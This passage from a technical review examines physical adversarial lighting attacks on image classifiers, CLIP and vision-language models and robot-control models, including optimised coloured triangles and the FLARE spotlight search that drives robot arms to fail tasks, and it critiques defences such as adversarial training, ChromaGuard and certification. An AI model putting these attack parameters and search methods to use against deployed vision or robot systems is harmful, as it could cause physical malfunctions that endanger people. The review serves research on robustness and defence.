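The optimised pattern had the strongest effect on only two of the six. Its averages cover all 200 patterns tried during the search, including the poor ones, so the best pattern alone would show a stronger effect. Still, switching on a white light was enough to stop the classifier from recognising the cat and the frog.

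### Coloured triangles on photographs and real objects

*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a coloured triangle of light both on a computer and in front of a camera. Nine numbers set the triangle's position, size, shape and colour. A genetic algorithm, which combines and randomly alters the best candidates from each round, searches for a triangle that lowers the model's confidence in the correct label and spreads its confidence over many wrong ones.

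The digital test uses the same 300 photographs and four CLIP models as ITA.

| | Digital test | Physical test |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 300 COCO photographs from 30 categories | Real objects from COCO's 80 categories, number not given |
| Light | Half-transparent triangle laid over the photograph | Triangle of coloured light from a flashlight |
| Pictures | One per photograph | Frames from phone videos of about 5 to 7 seconds, number not given |
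| Camera | None | Fixed on a tripod |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | Accuracy falls from 97% to 29% | Among the more affected |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | Falls from 98% to 23% | No ranking given |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | Falls from 98% to 36% | Among the more affected |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | Falls from 93% to 11% | Among the less affected |
| Questions about the picture | LLaVA-1.6 falls from 64% to 26% correct | Selected examples of wrong answers |

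The most vulnerable model differs between the two columns. OpenAI CLIP did worst in the digital test but was among the less affected in the physical test, while EVA-CLIP did best in the digital test but was among the more affected in the physical one. The digital ranking therefore predicts the physical ranking poorly, although the physical test may have included too few objects to rank the models reliably.

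One reason for the mismatch could be that the digital triangle doesn't behave like light. Ordinary blending at 50% transparency averages the pixel with the triangle's colour $c$:

$$I' = 0.5\,I + 0.5\,c$$

A white triangle raises a black pixel from 0 to about 128, although a flashlight would hardly brighten a black object. The triangle can also be black, which darkens a white pixel from 255 to about 128, something no flashlight can do. The overlay halves the contrast of everything beneath it, so it acts partly as a translucent sticker. It can cover at most about 5% of a square picture, but the search can place it over the most informative part of the object.

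The digital test also has no control with random triangles. The search tries up to 10,000 triangles per photograph, and the paper doesn't show how often a single random triangle would cause an error.

The physical success rates are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues report the share of frames in a video that the model gets wrong, and show example frames from successful attacks. At 30 frames a second, a six-second video has 180 frames, but they all show the same object under the same light from the same position. A high rate shows that the error is stable in that video, not that the attack would work on another object. It is more important to know how often the attack works across objects. That would require an average over all the objects tried, including failures, and each video's error rate without the triangle for comparison.

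In physical tests, one captioning model described a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink. Others mistook a backpack for a vase and a computer mouse for a remote control. Zhao and colleagues give no error rates for these tests. These and the other vision-language models in this section were open models released between 2021 and 2024.

### What can go wrong between the computer and the camera

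Liu and colleagues' renderer and the face formula both leave out the shadows that a real lamp casts. A bulb below a face casts the nose's shadow upwards, but the relit photograph still has the old shadow below the nose. The new shadow could restore the correct label or cause a different error.

A matt model leaves out the highlights that move across skin, plastic and varnish when the lamp or camera moves. *Physical-World Optical Adversarial Attacks on 3D Face Recognition*, by Li, Li and colleagues, describes uneven skin reflectance and unpredictable head movements as real-world difficulties for attacks on faces.

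**Repeated bounces.** Walls and furniture send light back onto the object from many directions, which softens the shading. In a closed room whose surfaces reflect half of the light, the bounces add up to

$$0.5 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^3 + \dots = 1$$

so the surfaces receive as much bounced light in total as direct light. Suppose the computed light gives one side of a face a brightness of 0.8 and the other 0.2, a ratio of 4 to 1. If bounced light adds 0.5 to both, the ratio falls to less than 2 to 1.

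**Exposure and white balance.** A camera with automatic settings counteracts changes in the light. One simple method of white balance multiplies each colour channel $c$ by a factor that makes the average colour of the picture grey:

$$I'_c = I_c\,\frac{\bar I}{\bar I_c}$$

Here $\bar I_c$ is the channel's average and $\bar I$ is the average over all three channels. If the attack makes everything 30% redder, the red values and their average rise together, so the tint cancels out. Automatic exposure similarly cancels changes in overall brightness. If a distant light affected a flat sign and the rest of the scene equally, ideal corrections would undo the whole attack. Only changes in shading between parts of the picture remain after correction. The corrections can also do harm, as the automatically exposed prints of Baek and colleagues showed. Nichols and Jasper add that even a fully manual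 camera has sensor noise, which matters most when an attack has only just changed the label.

**Lamps that can't produce the computed light.** Some computed lights are physically impossible because they are negative in places. Others are possible but need more lamps than the attacker has. A single distant lamp of strength $q$ in the direction $\mathbf{d}$ has the coefficients

$$U_{b,m} = q\,Y_{b,m}(\mathbf{d})$$

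Two angles and a strength therefore determine all nine coefficients in the face attack, so one bulb cannot produce most combinations of them. The light already in the room is also a problem, because lamps can only add to it. They have to supply the difference between the computed light and the room's light, so the attack fails wherever the room is already too bright.

Researchers could separate lamp errors from the other causes by making one more picture. They would record the real light, for example with a mirrored ball, and use the relighting program to apply it to the original photograph. If this relit picture still misleads the model but the photograph taken under the real lamps doesn't, the program has left out something such as a shadow, a highlight or the camera's corrections. If neither picture misleads the model, the lamps didn't match the computed light closely enough. Zhang and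 colleagues estimated the light on the volunteer's face while moving the bulb, so they could have relit the original photograph with their final estimate to find out how much of the lost effect was due to the lamp.

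## Training on adversarial lighting

Researchers can also feed the lights that make a classifier fail back into its training. This is a form of adversarial training, which looks for network weights $w$ that keep the error low even under the worst light allowed:

$$\min_w\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_{U\in B}\, \text{CrossEntropy}\big(f_w(r_s(U)),\, y_s\big)\Big]$$

Here $r_s(U)$ is the picture of scene $s$ under the light $U$, $y_s$ is its correct label, and $B$ is the set of permitted lights. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training. Nobody can find the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so in practice a program runs a short attack, adds the resulting picture to the training set with its correct label, and repeats this as the weights change.

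### One hundred rendered oranges

Liu and colleagues tried this with a 16-layer network, WideResNet, and CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in 100 categories, one of which is oranges. In every epoch (one pass through the training pictures), they added 100 rendered oranges:

1. They rendered 3D models of oranges from ten directions, against five shades from black to white that imitate the plain backgrounds of many CIFAR pictures.
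2. They ran the lighting attack against the network's current weights, from its usual starting light, and stopped at the first error or after 30 steps of 0.05.
3. They trained the network on the photographs and the relit oranges together.
4. They updated the lights in the next epoch, for 150 epochs in all.

Early in training, small changes in lighting were enough to cause an error. Later, the search needed drastic changes, and sometimes it found no error within 30 steps.

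The loop requires 15,000 attacks, so the renderer's speed matters a great deal. The attacks take about 12 hours at three seconds each, but would take about six weeks at the four minutes that Zeng and colleagues needed to attack the light.

Liu and colleagues put the hundred rendered pictures at only about 0.17% of the whole training set. But CIFAR-100 has only 500 training photographs of oranges, so the rendered pictures increased the number of orange images by a fifth, and the lighting in the rendered pictures kept changing.

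### What the photographs of oranges show

For the test, Liu and colleagues photographed real oranges in a laboratory while a projector cast different patterns of light on them. They took 500 photographs and averaged the accuracy of five networks for each condition.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on the 500 photographs | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 only | 4.6% | About 77% |
| CIFAR-100 and 100 oranges under random light | 40.4% | About 77% |
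| CIFAR-100 and 100 oranges under adversarial light | 65.8% | About 77% |

The experiment by Liu and colleagues measures how useful a kind of training is, not how well an attack works, because the researchers did not optimise the projected patterns to fool the networks.

The experiment's main strength is that it tests on real photographs, while most work on adversarial training tests only on computer-generated pictures. Training on the renderer's pictures still helped, even though the renderer does not model glossy peel or cast shadows.

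The first gain, of 35.8 percentage points, is weak evidence about the effect of lighting. The rendered oranges gave the network new pictures of oranges as well as varied light, and no network was trained on rendered oranges under unchanged light for comparison. Liu and colleagues also report no accuracy for oranges photographed in plain white light. The starting accuracy of 4.6% is so low that the laboratory's background, the framing or the camera may have caused many of the errors. Liu and colleagues' poster misleadingly labels the 40.4% condition "standard data augmentation", although its lights already varied.

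The second gain, of 25.4 points, is the fairer comparison because both conditions used the same number of rendered oranges. It is probably too large to be due to chance, although the paper doesn't report how much accuracy varied among the five networks. If the standard deviation were 10 points, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 6 points.

The random and adversarial lights had different ranges, however. The random lights changed each coefficient by up to 0.5 in either direction, which typically changes a pixel by about 0.21 of full brightness on a surface with $\rho = 0.5$. If each search step has a length of 0.05, a search that uses all 30 steps could change the same pixel by up to 0.63 in all three colours at once. The change could grow further if each epoch's search continued from the previous epoch's light, which is unclear from the paper. But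 the search stops at the first error, so many adversarial lights, especially early ones, were probably milder than the random ones.

Optimised lights may improve training more than random ones because many random lights produce pictures that the network already labels correctly with high confidence, and such pictures hardly change the weights. But the gain could also come from the strength of the light. Training with several ranges of random light and comparing the best with the adversarial lights would separate these explanations.

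Another weakness of the test is that every photograph shows an orange, so a network that called any round object under odd lighting an orange would score 100%. The CIFAR-100 accuracy would barely reveal this, because its test set has 100 pictures per category and mislabelling every apple as an orange would lower overall accuracy by at most one percentage point. Training could encourage this mistake. The red, green and blue coefficients vary separately, so the training images can include green and purple oranges, from which a network can learn to ignore colour. Photographs of apples and tennis balls under the same projector would have shown whether it did.

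### Robots under an optimised spotlight

*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) gives evidence of this problem in robots. It attacks vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The attack, FLARE, places a spotlight at a fixed point in the workspace and aims it at the centre. Six numbers describe the spotlight: its hue, saturation, colour brightness, intensity, height and beam angle. The light stays the same during and across tasks.

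The search tries to raise a score that combines how far the robot strays with whether it fails:

$$L = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\|\mathbf{P}_t-\mathbf{P}'_t\| + 2\,\|\mathbf{P}_T-\mathbf{P}'_T\| + 5F$$

$\mathbf{P}_t$ and $\mathbf{P}'_t$ are the positions of the robot's hand at time $t$ under normal and altered light, $S$ is the maximum number of steps, and $T$ is the time at which the run ends. $F$ is 1 if the task fails and 0 otherwise. The program tries 300 lamp settings. The first 50 are random, and the rest tend to resemble earlier settings that scored high. The program doesn't need derivatives or access to the model's weights.

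The main simulated tests used SmolVLA, a small model, on three groups of robot-arm tasks from the LIBERO collection. Watanabe and colleagues also trained a second version of SmolVLA on pictures with random edits to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. The table shows the share of tasks completed, with 500 runs per cell.

| Tasks | Training | Normal light | Random spotlight | Optimised spotlight |
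|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | No edits | 81.2% | 15.4% | 0.0% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | Random edits | 79.4% | 77.4% | 78.8% |
| LIBERO-Object | No edits | 89.4% | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | Random edits | 89.8% | 91.6% | 93.2% |
| LIBERO-10 | No edits | 58.4% | 22.4% | 0.0% |
| LIBERO-10 | Random edits | 50.2% | 49.2% | 47.2% |

The robot's hand strayed up to 115.5 cm from its normal path. OpenVLA, a larger public model, also did badly under optimised light, completing 1.6% to 11.2% of tasks instead of 54.8% to 84.0%.

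Random spotlights already caused most of the failures in SmolVLA. These lamps could have any colour, and the model had trained without such lamps and with shadows and reflections switched off, so the changes in lighting were not as minor as Watanabe and colleagues suggest when they describe the weakness as sensitivity to minor changes. Ordinary white lamps in a workshop would probably cause far fewer failures.

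The random edits seem to solve the problem completely. On LIBERO-Object, the retrained model even succeeds slightly more often under the optimised light than under normal light. But Watanabe and colleagues don't say whether they ran a new search against the retrained model. If they reused the lights that had defeated the original model, a new search might still find one that defeats the retrained one.

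To find out how the retrained model had become robust, the researchers removed all colour from its camera pictures. Its success rate on LIBERO-Object was 90.5%, compared with 89.8% in colour, while the original model's fell from 89.4% to 10.0%. That drop alone doesn't prove that the original model recognised objects by their colours, since grey pictures were unfamiliar to it. But the retrained model clearly didn't need colour. LIBERO tasks rarely require a robot to tell objects of the same shape apart by colour, so the scores can't reveal the loss of that ability.

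### Why ignoring coloured light can mean ignoring colour

In each colour channel $c$, a camera records only the product of a matt surface's albedo and the light that falls on it, $I_c = \rho_c\,E_c$. A red ball with albedos of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for red, green and blue has pixels with those values in white light of strength 1. A white ball with an albedo of 0.8 in all three channels looks the same in red light with strengths of 1, 0.125 and 0.125.

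If a network must give the same answer for a patch of surface under every coloured light, its answer can't depend on the patch's colour at all, because a light with $E_c = \rho'_c/\rho_c$ makes a surface with albedo $\rho$ look like one with any other albedo $\rho'$.

The rest of the picture offers a way out. If two surfaces receive the same light, it cancels when a network compares them:

$$\frac{I_c^{(1)}}{I_c^{(2)}} = \frac{\rho_c^{(1)}}{\rho_c^{(2)}}$$

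A network that knows the table is grey can therefore infer the colour of the lamp from the table and correct for it. According to *Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation*, theories of human vision often propose that people similarly estimate the light in a scene and compensate for it. *Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness* (2025) used 800 rendered pictures to test networks built to estimate the light, with five colours of light and eight lamp positions in each of 20 scenes. Changes in brightness alone made the networks' estimates less reliable.

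A red lamp tints the grey table as well as the ball, so a network can use the table's colour to correct for the light. Random hue edits remove this clue. They turn a red ball green or blue but leave the table grey, because grey has no hue. The network is then trained on the same instruction paired with balls of every colour, under light that looks white, and the easiest solution is to ignore the ball's colour.

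Training also can't help when the light removes the information that distinguishes two objects. Under a lamp that emits only red light, the green and blue values are zero everywhere, so the red ball and a pink one with albedos of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 produce identical pixels.

### A defence that leaves hue alone

Watanabe and colleagues' own defence, ChromaGuard, uses the same random edits except that it never changes the hue. It multiplies saturation by a factor between 0 and 4 and brightness by a factor between 0.2 and 3, and makes smaller changes to contrast and sharpness. It draws the edits at random and doesn't search for the worst one, although they present it as adversarial training.

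The test used a real robot arm with two cameras, whose automatic exposure and white balance stayed on. The spotlight was a programmable lamp outside the cameras' view. The researchers searched for lights in simulation, using only red, green and blue, and kept the one that worked best on the real robot. In the first task, the robot puts a red ball into a black bin. In the second, it picks the red or the blue ball, as instructed. The table gives the share of successful trials, out of 40 for the first task and 80 for the second.

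| Model and training | One ball, normal light | One ball, spotlight | Two colours, normal light | Two colours, spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, no edits | 67.5% | 0.0% | 78.8% | 21.3% |
| SmolVLA, random edits with hue | 77.5% | 67.5% | 48.8% | 37.5% |
| SmolVLA, ChromaGuard | 85.0% | 67.5% | 95.0% | 88.8% |
| π0.5, no edits | 77.5% | 25.0% | 47.5% | 18.8% |
| π0.5, random edits with hue | 77.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% | 47.5% |
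| π0.5, ChromaGuard | 80.0% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 55.0% |

SmolVLA without edits succeeded in 27 of 40 trials under normal light and in none under the spotlight, despite the cameras' automatic corrections. This is strong evidence that a real lamp can stop a robot from working. The physical test didn't include a plain white or randomly coloured spotlight, so it can't show how much the optimisation contributed. The simulation suggests that almost any strong coloured lamp would have done much of the damage.

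The loss of colour discrimination is just as clear for SmolVLA. Watanabe and colleagues report the share of failures that came from grasping the wrong ball, so the counts can be calculated. After training with hue edits, the robot picked the right ball and completed the task 39 times under normal light and grasped the wrong ball 37 times, which is about what choosing at random would give. Without the edits, it had grasped the wrong ball only twice.

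π0.5, a larger model, can't confirm the trade-off. Even without edits, it succeeded 38 times and grasped the wrong ball 35 times, so it had almost no colour discrimination to lose. Watanabe and colleagues suspect its original training. Its results do support the claim that random edits protect against the spotlight.

With ChromaGuard, SmolVLA never grasped the wrong ball under normal light and did so only twice under the spotlight. A model can therefore be robust to coloured light and still distinguish colours, at least when they are as far apart as red and blue. This robustness to a coloured lamp is surprising because the model was trained without any change of hue. The cameras' white balance may have removed part of the tint.

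Brightness probably mattered more than tint. When Watanabe and colleagues also kept the brightness fixed in training, the success rate with two colours under the spotlight fell from 88.8% to 60.0%. Narrowing the ranges for brightness and saturation reduced it to 45.0%, while fixing the saturation made almost no difference (87.5%). Each of these variants had only 40 trials, so small differences between the rates are weak evidence.

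Red and pink balls were harder to tell apart. ChromaGuard succeeded in 82.5% of 40 trials under normal light and 72.5% under the spotlight, and in all 11 failures under the spotlight the robot grasped the wrong ball. The model trained with hue edits succeeded in 50.0% and 37.5%, respectively. The defence has not been tested with lamps that change during a task, such as the switching lights of Li and colleagues.

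### Gains and costs of other training methods

Hanqing Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, retrained π0.5 on the worst cases their search found. They describe the light as a single bright spot, in the same form as the sources in *When Lighting Deceives*. In simulation, retraining lowered the average failure rate under the optimised spot from 12.3% to 6.3%. Failures under normal conditions rose from 4.0% to 5.0%.

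Whether that is a good bargain depends on how often such lights occur. If a share $q$ of all tasks takes place under a worst-case light and the rest under normal conditions, retraining reduces the total number of failures only if

$$6.0\,q > 1.0\,(1-q)$$

which means that $q$ must exceed one in seven. For a robot that meets such a light once a year, the retrained model would be slightly worse. The one-point cost is uncertain, though. With 500 runs in each of the four groups of tasks, its standard error would be about 0.7 points.

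The spot had no colour, which may be why it harmed π0.5 much less than the real spotlight did. Random spots raised π0.5's failure rate only from 4.0% to 5.0%. Because the spot was colourless, the results also don't show whether Liu, Ruan and colleagues' defence works against coloured light or the loss of colour.

*Lighting-Aware Representation Learning under Controllable Lighting Variation* instead trains a network to retain information about the lighting. The training pictures show a virtual house under ten lighting conditions. One part of the network learns to match views of the same place whatever the light, and another learns to match pictures with the same light. A simple classifier on top of the frozen network reached 21.70% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 20.23% without the lighting part. On ExDark, a collection of photographs taken in poor light, object accuracy hardly changed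 (28.9% with the lighting part and 28.7% without).

Giving the lighting part half of the network's output reduced ImageNet accuracy to 19.36%, lower than without that part. Replacing the ray-traced lights with edits to brightness, contrast, hue and similar properties produced gains of at most half a point, within the variation between runs. This comparison supports using rendered light in training, but none of the tests included an attack, so they don't show whether the network would resist an adversarial light.

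Lighting variation can also come from photographs. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a network that learns to turn dark pictures of German traffic signs into bright ones, and uses it to train classifiers. Ordinary classifiers were about 50% accurate on ten kinds of sign, and the new training improved accuracy by 10 to 20%. Such a network needs no 3D models, but it learns only the changes in its examples, in this case between night and day.

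### Guarantees against changes of light

Training on adversarial lighting can make errors rarer, but other lighting could still cause one even if an attack fails to find it. A certificate can rule this out within a stated limit, because it is a mathematical guarantee that no permitted change alters the classifier's answer.

The image formula for matt objects makes such a guarantee easier to state than one might expect. Because the picture is linear in the lighting coefficients, the condition is

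$$f\big(I(U)+J\,\Delta U\big) = y \quad \text{for all } \|\Delta U\|_\infty \le \delta$$

Multiplying by $J$ acts as an extra first layer of the network, so a program that verifies networks could take the 147 lighting coefficients as input instead of hundreds of thousands of pixel values. It would also exclude images that no change of lighting can produce, which a separate limit on each pixel would allow. Each guarantee would cover one object from one viewpoint, and proving it for a large network is slow. Nobody seems to have published such a guarantee for rendered lighting.

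The closest work on rendering is *Abstract Rendering* (2025), which handles scenes made of many soft blobs. It computes rigorous bounds on every picture a camera could record when the scene and the camera's position and orientation are uncertain. A verifier could then check a classifier on all pictures within those bounds.

For photographs, *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) certifies classifiers against gamma correction, which raises every pixel value to a power, $I' = I^{\gamma}$. Applying two corrections in a row multiplies their powers, so their logarithms add up. This allows the use of randomised smoothing, in which a program classifies many randomly altered copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. If $\ln\gamma$ varies with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the winning label receives a share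 $p$ of the votes, the answer is safe for

$$|\ln\gamma| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With $\sigma=0.3$ and $p=0.9$, the guarantee covers powers from 0.68 to 1.47. It takes a lot of computation, since the tests used 100,000 altered copies for each of 500 pictures. Gamma correction is also a poor substitute for a change of light. It treats all pixels of equal value alike, so it can't move a shadow or light an object from the other side.

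*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) offers guarantees for a whole vehicle or robot instead of single pictures. It divides operation into a bright and a dark scenario and estimates the vision system's errors in each from a separate set of pictures. It then uses these estimates to calculate how safe the vehicle or robot is over long periods. The guarantee depends on how well the two sets of pictures represent the lighting in operation, and a low sun or a single coloured lamp may fit neither set.
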